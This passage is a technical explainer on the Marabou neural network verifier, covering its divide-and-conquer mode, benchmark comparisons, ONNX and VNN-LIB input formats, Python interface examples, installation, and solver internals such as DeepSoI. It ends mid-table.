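With deduction switched on, Marabou can refute the query without splitting, using only its rules for single constraints. Rearranging the equation for s gives x = f1 − f2 − s, so x is at most the upper bound of f1, minus the lower bound of f2, minus 0.25. At first f1 ≤ 1 and f2 ≥ 0, so x ≤ 0.75. The first ReLU then gives f1 ≤ 0.75, so x ≤ 0.5. After five rounds, x is at most −0.25. From then on the second ReLU is active, and the lower bound of f2 rises as x falls. The ninth round gives x ≤ −1.25, which contradicts x ≥ −1.

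This kind of deduction can be slow, however. If the query required y ≥ x + 0.001, the same argument would take 2,001 rounds, while a single split would still resolve the query. Marabou therefore uses heuristics to decide when to run deduction.

### Divide and conquer

Marabou can also split a query by dividing the input region into parts and checking each part separately. Katz, Huang and colleagues called this the divide-and-conquer mode. It keeps a queue of queries, each paired with a time-out, and starts with the original query and an initial time-out T.

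1. Take a pair from the queue and run the solver on its query for at most the given time.
2. If the result is SAT, return SAT for the original query.
3. If the result is UNSAT, go on to the next pair, or return UNSAT if the queue is empty.
4. If the time runs out, divide the query's input region into k parts. Put the k new queries into the queue, with the old time-out multiplied by m.

The 2019 experiments used T = 5 seconds, k = 4 and m = 1.5. With these values, if the solver fails to settle the original query in 5 seconds, Marabou adds four smaller queries to the queue, each with a time-out of 7.5 seconds. If three of them are UNSAT after 2, 3 and 4 seconds and the last times out, Marabou splits that one into four more, each with a time-out of 11.25 seconds. One core would reach this point after 5 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 7.5 = 21.5 seconds. Four cores would reach it after 12.5 seconds, with three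 of them idle for the first five.

The parts cover the whole region, so the property holds if every part is UNSAT. The growing time-outs give difficult parts more time, reaching almost five minutes per part after ten levels of division.

Division can save time even on a single core, because smaller regions make deduction more effective. In query B, for example, the range of x can be divided into [−1, −0.5], [−0.5, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. No part crosses zero, so both ReLUs are fixed in each one, and the linear constraints contradict each other without a case split.

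A run that times out contributes nothing to the proof. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, who renamed the method Split-and-Conquer, proved that such runs are a minority. If an UNSAT query causes t time-outs and each adds k new runs, the total including the original run is n = kt + 1. The fraction that time out is t/n, which is less than 1/k. With k = 4, fewer than a quarter of the runs time out. The share of time wasted can be larger than the share of runs that time out, because each of those runs uses its full time allowance.

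The running time depends heavily on where the program cuts. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues compare a cut that produces parts taking 10 and 300 seconds with one that produces parts taking 150 and 160 seconds. Both add up to 310 seconds of work, but on two cores the first takes 300 seconds and the second 160. To choose which input's range to cut, the 2019 version ran the network on many sample inputs, which took considerable time. A simpler rule is to cut the input with the widest range. Both rules worked reasonably well on networks with few inputs.

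Neither rule for dividing inputs worked well for images, where narrowing one pixel out of hundreds fixes the state of hardly any ReLUs. In the 2020 experiments, which limited each query to one hour, Marabou solved 141 of 180 ACAS Xu queries on one core without division, and 175 on eight cores with divided inputs. On 300 queries about networks that read handwritten digits from 784 pixels, it solved 151 on one core without division, but only 97 on eight cores with divided inputs. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues therefore added a way to divide queries by ReLU state instead.

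The mode is still available, and Isac's 2026 tutorial includes it. *Marabou*'s later README suggests it for users with many threads and recommends a different parallel mode for fewer than about 30.

### The 2019 experiments

Katz, Huang and colleagues compared Marabou with Reluplex, ReluVal and Planet. Planet is a 2017 verifier that also combines case splits with linear programming. The tests used 180 ACAS Xu queries, 500 from the CollisionDetection set published with Planet, and 81 from the TwinStream set in Bunel and colleagues' comparison of verifiers. Each query had a one-hour limit, and Marabou ran in divide-and-conquer mode on four cores.

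| Rival | Queries | Outcome on four cores |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | 180 ACAS Xu, 500 CollisionDetection, 81 TwinStream | Marabou was generally faster |
| ReluVal | 180 ACAS Xu | ReluVal was generally faster, though Marabou won on some queries |

The team did not run ReluVal on the other two sets because of technical difficulties. The comparison with Reluplex covered the 180 ACAS Xu queries, and the paper describes Marabou as a significant improvement on its predecessor. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the new simplex core rather than the symbolic bounds, the division of inputs and the additional processor cores. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) gives some outside evidence from a test of properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, with both Reluplex and Marabou running without parallelism. Reluplex was slow compared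 with the other methods.

Marabou caught up with ReluVal as the number of cores grew, and with 64 cores it was faster on average over the ACAS Xu properties. Both tools solved all the queries within two hours, except for a few on which ReluVal crashed. On an ordinary computer, ReluVal would still have been the better choice for these networks.

Katz, Huang and colleagues concluded that Marabou needed more reasoning at the level of the whole network, which was a key part of ReluVal. The results are consistent with this, but ReluVal also searched differently. It divided the input region eagerly and did little work on each part, whereas Marabou ran a simplex search on each. A later comparison by Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues shows how much this could matter on the aircraft networks. On eight cores, Neurify proved 133 ACAS Xu queries UNSAT in 24 minutes total, while Marabou with divided inputs took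 13.6 hours to prove 130. However, Marabou solved slightly more queries overall, 175 to Neurify's 172, when SAT answers are included.

The 2019 results therefore provide little evidence about whether writing a new simplex solver was worthwhile. The new core removed the overhead of exchanging data with GLPK, but Katz, Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet made much use of its flexibility. Marabou still solved the linear and piecewise-linear constraints relatively separately, and they expected a significant gain from solving them together. They also planned better heuristics, more network-level analysis and further engineering of the simplex core. In 2024, Wu and colleagues described the first version's support for network-level reasoning as limited. By then Marabou could also use an outside solver again, and the later README advises users who want the best speed to let Gurobi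 solve the linear programs instead of Marabou's own simplex core.

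## How does a user give Marabou a network and a property?

Reluplex users had to write each property in C++ and compile it. Marabou 2.0 accepts queries from files on the command line, from Python programs and from C++ programs. Wu and colleagues explain that all three methods store the network and the property together in the same kind of object, an InputQuery. It contains the variables with their bounds, the linear equations and inequalities, and non-linear constraints such as ReLUs.

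### File formats

Most users supply two files, one for the network and one for the property.

| Format | Contents | In use since | Position in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ source code | A property, compiled into the program | Reluplex, 2017 | Possible through the C++ interface, but no longer necessary |
| NNet | A fully connected ReLU network | Reluplex, 2017 | Supported, likely to disappear |
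| Property text file | Linear inequalities on inputs and outputs | Marabou, 2019 | Supported |
| TensorFlow protobuf | A network saved by TensorFlow | Marabou, 2019 | Supported, likely to disappear |
| ONNX | A network from any of many training libraries | 2020 or earlier, at first only through Python | Main network format |
| VNN-LIB 1.0 | A property of a single network | Added after the first version | Supported |
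| Marabou query file | The complete set of constraints | Before version 2.0 | Supported |

The NNet format lists the weights and biases of a fully connected ReLU network as plain text. It cannot describe convolutions or other activation functions. It also contains constants for scaling the inputs and outputs. The ACAS Xu networks need these because networks train better on numbers of similar size, and one of their inputs is a distance of up to 60,760 feet while another is an angle of at most a few radians.

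Scaling subtracts a mean from each input and divides the result by a range. With a mean of 20,000 feet and a range of 60,000 feet, for example, a distance of 1,500 feet becomes (1,500 − 20,000)/60,000, or about −0.31. By default, a property has to use these scaled numbers. Marabou's API documentation describes a `normalize` option that builds the scaling into the network's weights, so the user can write 1,500 instead.

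The property text file removed the need to compile anything. Each line is a linear inequality, with x0, x1 and so on for the inputs and y0, y1 and so on for the outputs. Query A from the first section, which looks for an output of at least 0.5 when the input is between −1 and 1, takes three lines:

```
x0 >= -1
x0 <= 1
y0 >= 0.5
```

For query B, which looks for an output that exceeds the input by at least 0.25, the last line becomes `+y0 -x0 >= 0.25`. All the lines must hold at once, so this format cannot express "at least one of these inequalities holds". A user who wants to prove that the aircraft network always advises "strong right" still needs four property files, one for each of the other advisories.

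The first version of Marabou also read networks from TensorFlow, Google's training library, which saves them as protocol buffers (protobuf), a compact binary format. The older API documentation for *Marabou* lists "frozen" graphs, which store the trained weights as constants, and the SavedModel format of TensorFlow 1 and 2. TensorFlow users therefore no longer had to convert their networks to NNet, but this did not help users of other libraries.

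ONNX solved that problem because many training libraries can export to it. At first, only Marabou's Python code could read it. An older Marabou README therefore recommends a script, `runMarabou.py`, which takes the same arguments as the compiled program but also accepts ONNX files. By version 2.0, ONNX had become the main network format, and Wu and colleagues expected the project to eventually phase out NNet and TensorFlow files.

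ONNX's operations have no formal definition, which is a weakness when the format is used as a basis for proofs. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) note that a working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of the operations precisely, but had not yet announced a release date. Until the group releases its definitions, verifier developers have to rely on informal descriptions of what each operation computes.

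### An ONNX file and a VNN-LIB file on the command line

VNN-LIB is the counterpart of ONNX for properties. Its syntax resembles that of SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT solvers, in which an operator comes before its arguments. Three of Marabou's developers, Guy Amir, Omri Isac and Guy Katz, were among the authors of the 2023 paper on version 1.0. Names that begin with X refer to the network's inputs and names that begin with Y to its outputs. Query A looks like this:

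```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 0.5))
```

If this file is called `query_a.vnnlib` and the two-ReLU network is in `tiny.onnx`, the command is:

```
Marabou tiny.onnx query_a.vnnlib
```

A user who has compiled Marabou from source replaces `Marabou` with the path to the program, usually `build/Marabou`. Options go at the end of the command. Isac's tutorial demonstrates `--snc --num-workers n` to run the divide-and-conquer mode on n threads, `--branch` to choose the branching heuristic, and `--prove-unsat` to produce proofs of UNSAT answers.

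VNN-LIB also has an `or` operator, so a single file can cover all four ways the network might fail to advise "strong right". The operator also suits robustness queries about image classifiers, where there can be several wrong classes.

For query B, the last line would be `(assert (>= Y_0 (+ X_0 0.25)))`. This may not work in every verifier, because version 1.0 has no formal grammar and, according to Roy and colleagues, solvers have implemented incompatible variants of the language. Most competition properties limit the inputs and compare the outputs with one another, whereas query B compares an output with an input.

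Unlike the other formats, Marabou's own query file contains the whole query. Every interface can read and write this format, and Python users can save a query with the function `saveQuery`. A user can build a complicated query in Python and then run it from the command line, perhaps on another machine. The format's main limitation is that it is specific to Marabou, so anyone comparing several verifiers still needs ONNX and VNN-LIB.

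### Queries in Python

Maraboupy is Marabou's Python interface. According to Marabou's documentation, it calls the C++ solver through pybind11, a library that connects Python to C++ code. Isac's tutorial describes this documentation as outdated. For example, its contents list (Marabou, 2020) has no entry for VNN-LIB or for the shorter constraint syntax introduced in version 2.0.

The base interface can build a query from scratch. The program below states queries A and B in full, omitting only the import lines. It uses the same variable names as the earlier sections, including s for y − x.

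```python
x, b1, b2, f1, f2, y, s = range(7)

def add_equation(query, terms):
    eq = MarabouCore.Equation()
    for coefficient, variable in terms:
        eq.addAddend(coefficient, variable)
    eq.setScalar(0)
    query.addEquation(eq)

def tiny_network():
    query = MarabouCore.InputQuery()
    query.setNumberOfVariables(7)
    query.setLowerBound(x, -1)
    query.setUpperBound(x, 1)
    add_equation(query, [(1, b1), (-1, x)])           # b1 = x
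    add_equation(query, [(1, b2), (1, x)])            # b2 = -x
    add_equation(query, [(1, y), (-1, f1), (1, f2)])  # y = f1 - f2
    add_equation(query, [(1, s), (-1, y), (1, x)])    # s = y - x
    MarabouCore.addReluConstraint(query, b1, f1)
    MarabouCore.addReluConstraint(query, b2, f2)
    return query

query_a = tiny_network()
query_a.setLowerBound(y, 0.5)

query_b = tiny_network()
query_b.setLowerBound(s, 0.25)

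options = Marabou.createOptions(verbosity=0)
for query in (query_a, query_b):
    result, values, stats = Marabou.solve_query(query, options=options)
    print(result, values)
```

Marabou identifies variables only by number, starting from 0, so the first line gives the seven numbers readable names. An equation sets a sum of terms equal to a constant, where each term is a coefficient times a variable. All the constants here are 0, but a node with a bias would need a nonzero constant. For example, b = 2x + 3 becomes b − 2x = 3.

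`addReluConstraint` takes the ReLU's input variable first and its output variable second. Other activation functions have similar calls, such as `addSignConstraint` for the sign function. The program sets bounds only for x and the variable the query is about, because Marabou can derive bounds for the others.

The variable s equals y − x, so the condition y ≥ x + 0.25 becomes the bound s ≥ 0.25. Query A does not need s, but including it does not affect the result, since s can take whatever value y − x has.

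The program follows the interface of the packaged release, maraboupy 2.0.0, and differs from Isac's slides in three calls. The slides list the arguments of `addAddend` in the opposite order, set the constant with `eq.scalar = c`, and start the solver with `Marabou.solve(query)`. Swapping the arguments of `addAddend` in this program causes an error, because −1 is not a valid variable number.

For query A the result is SAT, and `values` contains a value for every variable, including the hidden ones. The input `values[x]` can be anything from 0.5 to 1. For query B the result is UNSAT, so there are no values to return. During preprocessing, Marabou merges variables that must be equal and removes those that are constant, which changes how the variables are numbered. It keeps a table of the old and new numbers so that it can return the solution under the user's numbering.

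Isac's slides also show a query in matrix form, with AV = 0 for the equations, l ≤ V ≤ u for the bounds, and a list of activation constraints. His example has three ReLUs and two inputs, each between 1 and 2, and the query requires the output to be −1. One equation sets the output y to f2 + 2f3, where f2 and f3 are ReLU outputs. ReLU outputs are never negative, so y cannot be −1, and no search is needed to show that the query is UNSAT.

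### The shorter "Pythonic" interface

Few users would enter a real network one equation at a time. The function `Marabou.read_onnx` creates all the variables, equations and activation constraints from a file and records which variables are the inputs and outputs. Version 2.0 added a layer that lets the user write the property almost as on paper. `Var` turns a variable's number into an object that Python can use in arithmetic and comparisons:

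```python
def load():
    Q = Marabou.read_onnx("tiny.onnx")
    X, Y = Q.inputVars[0], Q.outputVars[0]
    Q.addConstraint(Var(X[0]) >= -1)
    Q.addConstraint(Var(X[0]) <= 1)
    return Q, X, Y

A, X, Y = load()
A.addConstraint(Var(Y[0]) >= 0.5)
A.solve()

B, X, Y = load()
B.addConstraint(Var(Y[0]) - Var(X[0]) >= 0.25)
B.solve()
```

`inputVars` and `outputVars` are lists because a network can have several input and output arrays. The code takes the first array of each kind and indexes it as a plain list of numbers. An image network would need more indices, such as a pixel's row and column.

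A user can use both interfaces on the same object. After loading the file, a user could set the bounds for query A with `setLowerBound` and `setUpperBound` instead. The newer layer helps most with query B, which no longer needs the extra variable s or a separate equation.

Reading a network from a file can also introduce errors. If the reader misinterprets an operation, Marabou may correctly solve a query about the wrong network. If the answer is SAT, the user can usually catch the mistake by running the counterexample through the real network, but an UNSAT answer has no counterexample to run. Marabou's documentation includes a function, `findError`, that evaluates the network at a chosen input with both Marabou and the original software and returns the difference. A few such tests catch gross errors, such as a missing layer or the wrong scaling, but cannot prove that the translation is right.

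### Writing constraints by hand

The standard files can describe one network with conditions on its inputs and outputs, which is not enough for many questions. With Maraboupy, users can add any linear constraint to a query, and any non-linear constraint that Marabou supports.

Some questions involve several networks. Global robustness, which Reluplex tested on small networks, compares the outputs of two copies of a network on nearby inputs. For the two-ReLU network, the variables of the first copy could be numbers 0 to 5 and those of the second 6 to 11. If x and x′ are the two inputs, y and y′ the outputs, and both inputs lie in [−1, 1], the query adds three inequalities:

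- x − x′ ≤ 0.1
- x′ − x ≤ 0.1
- y − y′ ≥ 0.2

This network's output equals its input, so the outputs cannot differ by more than 0.1 and the query is UNSAT. The opposite case, y′ − y ≥ 0.2, needs no separate query because the two copies are interchangeable.

The copies can also represent successive moments. Wu and colleagues describe queries with k copies of a robot's control network, in which equations connect each decision to the robot's next state. Adding an equation that makes the last state equal to the first turns the query into a search for infinite loops.

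Other questions concern hidden neurons. The user can require a ReLU to be active by setting the lower bound of its input to 0, or inactive by setting the upper bound to 0. In query A, for instance, `query_a.setLowerBound(b2, 0)` requires the second ReLU to be active. Since b2 = −x, x can then be at most 0, so the output cannot reach 0.5 and the query becomes UNSAT. Researchers have used such constraints to test whether a certain pattern of active and inactive neurons always leads to the same prediction.

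Some networks are difficult or impossible to save as ONNX files. Wu and colleagues give two examples. Graph neural networks, whose connections follow the structure of the input data, are hard to represent directly in ONNX. Quantized networks replace floating-point numbers with integers to use less memory and run faster, and the training library PyTorch could not save them in standard ONNX. In both cases, researchers wrote the network as constraints in Python. For the quantized networks, they used two further constraint types, Round and Clip. Clip limits a number to a given range.

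Marabou can also apply the whole-network analysis it uses for files to a hand-written query. To do so, it tries to work out the layers from the constraints. In the robot example, it recognises the chain of controllers and state changes as one long network, with the first state as its input and the last as its output. If it cannot recognise a network, it skips this analysis, which usually leads to looser bounds and more case splits.

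No other software checks an encoding that the user writes by hand, so a misplaced sign in an equation can make a query UNSAT for the wrong reason. One precaution is to fix the inputs to known values, solve the query without the property, and compare the returned outputs with those of the real network.

### VNN-LIB 2.0

The standard files limit other verifiers in the same way. Roy and colleagues describe the usual workaround for questions about several networks as merging them into a single ONNX file before verification. The merged file doesn't record when two of its parts are copies of the same network, so the solver cannot reuse bounds from one copy in the other. It also differs from the file that runs in the finished product.

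Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB deals with this directly. The standard came out on 14 December 2025, when Daggitt (2025) announced it in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. Matthew Daggitt is also one of the authors of the Marabou 2.0 paper. A query in the new format begins with its version number and then declares each network, with names, number types and array sizes for its inputs and outputs. After the version line, the global robustness query from above looks like this:

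```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [1])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= V[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= V[0] 1.0))
(assert (<= (- X[0] V[0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- V[0] X[0]) 0.1))
(assert (>= (- Y[0] W[0]) 0.2))
```

The line `equal-to f` means both declarations refer to the same ONNX file, so a solver can reuse results it derives for one copy on the other. A similar line, `isomorphic-to`, is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. The command `declare-hidden` names a value inside the network so that a property can constrain it.

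The number types resolve an ambiguity in version 1.0. Networks normally run in floating-point arithmetic, but many verifiers treat their values as exact real numbers, and a property can hold in one arithmetic and fail in the other. In version 2.0, a type such as `float32` refers to the arithmetic the network uses. The type `real` lets the solver use real numbers, and whoever writes the query accepts that rounding may make the answer wrong. Existing verifiers can therefore adopt the standard before adding support for floating-point reasoning.

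Roy and colleagues also gave VNN-LIB a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each query means. They wrote both in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs, to make sure the parts fit together. ONNX has no such mathematical definition, and new versions of it may add operations or number types. So they listed what any network format must supply, including its number types and a function that each network computes, and defined VNN-LIB in terms of that list. A new ONNX version then requires a new entry for the list but no new version of VNN-LIB.

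According to Daggitt, a verifier's developers have to add one of the ready-made parsers, adapt the code that goes through the property, and support a standard command line. The verifier does not have to handle every new feature. Its `supports` command reports what it can do, for instance that it accepts only one network per query. VNN-LIB's solver database runs this command on each registered verifier and makes the results searchable.

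Marabou does not appear to read VNN-LIB 2.0 yet. The packaged release dates from 2024, well before the new standard was finished. Isac's tutorial of July 2026 shows Marabou with VNN-LIB files but describes version 2.0 of the format only as a major update in progress. For now, Marabou's users should write their property files in VNN-LIB 1.0.

Marabou could already solve many of the queries that the new format can express, since Maraboupy accepts several networks and constraints on hidden neurons, but it has no translator for the format. A user could write one in Python. The package from VNN-LIB reads version 2.0 files and can rewrite their conditions in a simpler form, and the user's script could then pass these to Maraboupy one constraint at a time.

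### Installation and supported systems

The simplest way to install Marabou is with pip, Python's package manager:

```
pip install maraboupy
```

This installs both the Python interface and the command-line program. An earlier package had a longer name, and piwheels' *maraboupy-NeuralNetworkVerification* lists only one release of it, version 0.0.0, from 21 February 2021. Version 2.0.0 of the present package followed in about April 2024. Two months later, Ecosyste.ms' *maraboupy-neuralnetworkverification* recorded 168 downloads in the previous month for the new package and 7 for the old one. Neither figure includes people who compiled Marabou from source, which had long been the standard method.

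Version 2.0.0 was still the latest release in November 2025, and it is starting to show its age. According to the package page for *Marabou*, it supports Python 3.8 to 3.11 on Linux and macOS, and only on 64-bit Intel-type processors. The package contains compiled files for these combinations and no source code, so pip has nothing to install on Python 3.12 or later. The same applies to a version of Python built for the ARM processors in newer Macs. Users of these systems can install an older Python or compile Marabou themselves. After downloading the source code from GitHub into a folder called `Marabou`, they run two commands:

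```
cmake -S Marabou -B Marabou/build
cmake --build Marabou/build
```

The first command prepares the build and the second compiles the program. CMake, a tool for building C++ programs, must be version 3.16 or later. CMake also fetches the libraries that Marabou needs: Boost (a general C++ library), OpenBLAS (for matrix arithmetic) and pybind11. Building Marabou takes much less work than building Reluplex did. After compilation, the user adds the Marabou folder to Python's search path. Anyone who needs only the command-line program can leave out the Python interface by adding `-DBUILD_PYTHON=OFF` to the first command. Another option adds Gurobi.

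Marabou no longer supports Windows. The older installation guide explains how to compile it there with Microsoft's Visual Studio 2017, but these instructions work only for versions of the code up to commit 0fc1d10. A Windows user now has to use that old code or run Marabou in a Linux environment, such as a virtual machine.

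## What changed inside the solver by version 2.0?

Once a query reaches the solver, three modules work on it:

1. The preprocessor simplifies the query and tightens its bounds.
2. The network-level reasoner works out the network's layers and uses them to tighten the bounds further.
3. The SMT solver searches for a solution and splits cases where necessary.

The last two modules alternate. At every new point in the search, the network-level reasoner runs again with the latest bounds and passes its results back to the SMT solver. Wu and colleagues call these modules, together with an optional connection to Gurobi, the Engine. Two more modules are built on top of the Engine. One runs several copies of it in parallel, and the other handles curved activation functions such as the sigmoid.

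### Preprocessing

The preprocessor goes through all the constraints repeatedly and derives narrower bounds from each. For example, query A requires y ≥ 0.5 in the two-ReLU network. Since y = f1 − f2 and f2 is at least 0, f1 must be at least 0.5. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so b1 equals f1, and x is also at least 0.5. Then b2 = −x is at most −0.5, so the second ReLU is inactive. Both ReLUs are now linear, so Marabou removes them, leaving only a linear program.

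The first version of Marabou had this pass too, but it could take up much of the running time. Version 2.0 uses a better data structure for it, which made the pass about 60 times faster.

Propagation can also refute query B (y ≥ x + 0.25), but it takes nine rounds. To see what the other modules do, suppose that the preprocessor stops early in both queries, having established only that x, b1 and b2 lie in [−1, 1] and that f1 and f2 lie in [0, 1].

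### Case splits that only change bounds

Another preprocessing pass adds an auxiliary variable for each ReLU. For the first ReLU in the example, it adds

f1 − b1 = a1, with a1 ≥ 0

The new variable is the amount by which the ReLU's output exceeds its input. This is 0 when the ReLU is active and −b1 when it is inactive. The solver can now express either case by changing one bound:

| Case | Without the auxiliary variable | With it |
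|---|---|---|
| Active | New equation f1 = b1, and b1 ≥ 0 | a1 ≤ 0 |
| Inactive | f1 = 0 and b1 ≤ 0 | f1 ≤ 0 |

The two forms are equivalent. In the active case, a1 ≤ 0 and a1 ≥ 0 give a1 = 0, so f1 = b1. Since f1 ≥ 0, b1 ≥ 0 too. In the inactive case, f1 = 0, so a1 = −b1, and a1 ≥ 0 gives b1 ≤ 0.

Changing bounds instead of adding equations during the search saves work in simplex. Adding an equation meant computing the tableau again from scratch, and Marabou also had to save the whole tableau before a split so that it could return to it later. A changed bound leaves the equations as they are. The current values may violate the new bound, but simplex can start repairing the violation immediately from the existing tableau.

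In query B, the auxiliary variables also make the contradiction easy to see. The query requires s = y − x to be at least 0.25, and s equals f1 − f2 − x. Since a1 = f1 − x and a2 = f2 + x, the same quantity can be written in two ways:

- s = a1 − f2
- s = f1 − a2

In the active case, a1 ≤ 0 and f2 ≥ 0, so the first equation gives s ≤ 0. In the inactive case, f1 ≤ 0 and a2 ≥ 0, so the second equation gives s ≤ 0. Refuting each case therefore takes one changed bound and one equation.

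The developers measured a reduction of more than 50% in the simplex engine's running time from avoiding new equations. Memory use also fell greatly, because Marabou no longer stores copies of the tableau. However, each ReLU now needs one more variable and one more equation. In Isac's tutorial, for example, the tableau for a network with three ReLUs has four equations for the network and three for the auxiliary variables.

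The same method works for other piecewise-linear constraints. For y = max(x1, x2), Marabou adds the variables a1 = y − x1 and a2 = y − x2, both at least 0. The two cases are a1 ≤ 0, where y equals x1, and a2 ≤ 0, where y equals x2.

### Undoing a split

When a branch fails, the solver has to restore the bounds and ReLU states that held before the split. Version 2.0 keeps this information in data structures that restore themselves, an idea from the SMT solver CVC4. Each split raises a counter called the context level, and the data structures save their contents. When the solver backtracks, the counter falls and the data structures restore their old contents.

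Suppose the solver splits on the first ReLU in query B. At level 0, b1 lies in [−1, 1]. The active case raises the level to 1 and narrows the range to [0, 1]. When this case leads to a contradiction, the solver returns to level 0, where the range is [−1, 1] again, and tries the inactive case. The search code is much simpler because it contains no instructions for copying bounds. Wu and colleagues also saw the change as preparation for clause learning, a more advanced search method.

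### The network's layers

The network-level reasoner is new in version 2.0. It stores the network as a graph of layers and records each layer's weights, the layers that feed into it, and the query variables that belong to its nodes.

Marabou infers these layers from the constraints. In the two-ReLU network, x is the input. The equations b1 = x and b2 = −x depend only on x, so b1 and b2 can form the next layer. The ReLU constraints then give f1 and f2, and the equation for y gives the output. The variable s = y − x depends on variables from two different layers, so representing it requires a graph of layers rather than a simple chain. Real networks with residual connections, which skip over layers, have the same structure.

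The reasoner offers seven ways to tighten bounds:

1. Interval bound propagation calculates each node's range from the ranges of the nodes before it.
2. Symbolic bound propagation, which the first version already had, expresses bounds in terms of the network's inputs.
3. DeepPoly/CROWN analysis gives each node one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier nodes.
4. LP-based tightening minimises and maximises a node's value over the convex relaxation.
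5. Forward-backward analysis also works backwards from the conditions on the output.
6. MILP-based tightening works like the LP-based method, but with exact ReLUs instead of relaxed ones.
7. Iterative propagation looks for ReLUs that can only be in one state and uses each result to look for more.

DeepPoly/CROWN is the default. Methods 4 to 7 need an outside LP solver, and all except the first can run on several threads.

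The methods differ in cost and precision. For query B, four of them give these upper limits for s:

| Method | Upper limit for s |
|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 2 |
| DeepPoly/CROWN | 1 |
| LP-based | 0.5 |
| MILP-based | 0 |

Interval propagation treats y and x as unrelated, so it allows y = 1 with x = −1. DeepPoly keeps the connection between them. It uses the upper side of the triangle for the first ReLU, f1 ≤ (x + 1)/2, and one lower side for the second, for instance f2 ≥ 0. These give s ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x = (1 − x)/2, which is at most 1. The linear program can use both lower sides of the triangle at once, which lowers the limit to 0.5. The query requires s ≥ 0.25, so only the exact method refutes it without a split.

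After a split, the faster DeepPoly analysis is enough. In the active case, x is at least 0, so the second ReLU is inactive and s is exactly 0. The inactive case gives the same result. This is why repeating a fast analysis at every step of the search is useful.

The reasoner can also run the network on particular inputs, which saves some of the work in LP-based tightening. If one permitted input makes a node positive, its ReLU is not always inactive, so Marabou can skip the linear program that would check for this. The idea comes from another verifier, NNV.

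### DeepSoI: searching between splits

The biggest change to the search is DeepSoI, which replaced the Reluplex procedure as the default. Reluplex alternates between simplex steps and ReLU repairs, and each can undo the other until the solver reaches the repair limit and has to split. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) proposed DeepSoI in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*. It satisfies the linear constraints throughout the search and gradually reduces the errors in the ReLUs.

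SoI stands for "sum of infeasibilities", the total by which variables exceed their bounds. Simplex can minimise this total to find a solution, and DeepSoI does the same with the errors in activation functions. Its linear program includes the triangle relaxation of every unstable ReLU, and the cost of a ReLU is

min(f − b, f)

The first term is the error if the ReLU is meant to be active, and the second if it is meant to be inactive. Inside the triangle, neither term is negative, and the smaller one is 0 exactly when f = max(0, b). A solution of the relaxation is therefore a real counterexample if the smaller terms sum to 0 over all the ReLUs.

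The spurious solution of query B from the first section has x = 0, f1 = 0.25 and f2 = 0. Both b1 and b2 are 0, so the costs are:

- First ReLU: min(0.25 − 0, 0.25) = 0.25
- Second ReLU: min(0 − 0, 0) = 0
- Total: 0.25

The auxiliary variable a1 equals f1 − b1, so the first ReLU's cost is min(a1, f1). A case split sets one of these two terms to 0.

A linear program cannot minimise this cost directly, because the minimum of two terms is not a linear function. If the solver decides in advance which term to count for each ReLU, however, the total becomes linear. DeepSoI therefore searches over these choices:

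1. It solves the relaxed linear program. If there is no solution, this branch is UNSAT. If the solution satisfies every ReLU, the answer is SAT.
2. It picks a term for each ReLU according to whether the solution makes it active or inactive, and minimises the total.
3. If the minimum is 0, the answer is SAT. Otherwise it picks a ReLU at random, swaps its term for the other one and minimises again.
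4. If the new minimum is no higher than the old one, it keeps the swap. If the new minimum is higher by d, it keeps the swap with probability e^(−βd), where β is a fixed setting.
5. After a set number of rejected swaps, it gives up, and the solver splits a ReLU.

The 2022 experiments used β = 10 and stopped after two rejected swaps. With this β, DeepSoI accepts an increase of 0.05 about 61% of the time and an increase of 0.5 less than 1% of the time. Accepting some increases lets the search leave a combination of terms that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. Each swap changes only the quantity being minimised, so the LP solver can continue from its previous solution.

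With two ReLUs there are four possible choices of terms. The lowest cost for each is:

| Term for the first ReLU | Term for the second ReLU | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 − b1 (active) | f2 − b2 (active) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| f1 − b1 (active) | f2 (inactive) | 0 | 0.25 |
| f1 (inactive) | f2 − b2 (active) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| f1 (inactive) | f2 (inactive) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Suppose the relaxation of query A first returns x = 0, f1 = 0.5 and f2 = 0. Inputs of 0 count as active, so the search starts in the first row with a cost of 0.5. If it then swaps the second ReLU's term, the linear program reaches a cost of 0 at x = 0.5, f1 = 0.5 and f2 = 0, which is a true counterexample.

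In query B, no choice brings the cost to 0. DeepSoI could try all four choices here and report UNSAT, but n unstable ReLUs have 2^n choices, which is too many to try in a network of realistic size. If a counterexample exists, the probability of finding it approaches 1 as the search continues, but there is no limit on how long that takes. Failing to find a counterexample therefore doesn't prove that none exists, so Marabou still needs case splits to prove a property.

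### Choosing the next split

DeepSoI also helps decide which ReLU to split. Each ReLU has a score that starts at 0. Whenever the search tries swapping its term, Marabou updates the score:

new score = γ × old score + (1 − γ) × change in cost

The score uses the absolute value of the change in cost. In the 2022 experiments γ was 0.5, so the swap in query A, which lowers the cost by 0.5, gives the second ReLU a score of 0.25. If a later swap changed the cost by 0.1, the score would fall to 0.175.

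Marabou splits the ReLU with the highest score, because fixing a ReLU that strongly affects the cost should either bring the search closer to a counterexample or expose a contradiction sooner. The scores are unreliable at the start, so the solver uses a fixed order for the first few levels of the search tree.

### The evidence for DeepSoI

Wu, Zeljić and colleagues tested DeepSoI on 990 queries, 90 for each of eleven networks. The networks classified handwritten digits, small photographs or traffic signs, or estimated an aircraft's distance from the centre of a taxiway. Each query ran on one thread with a one-hour limit, and Gurobi solved the linear programs.

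| Method | Queries solved |
|---|---|
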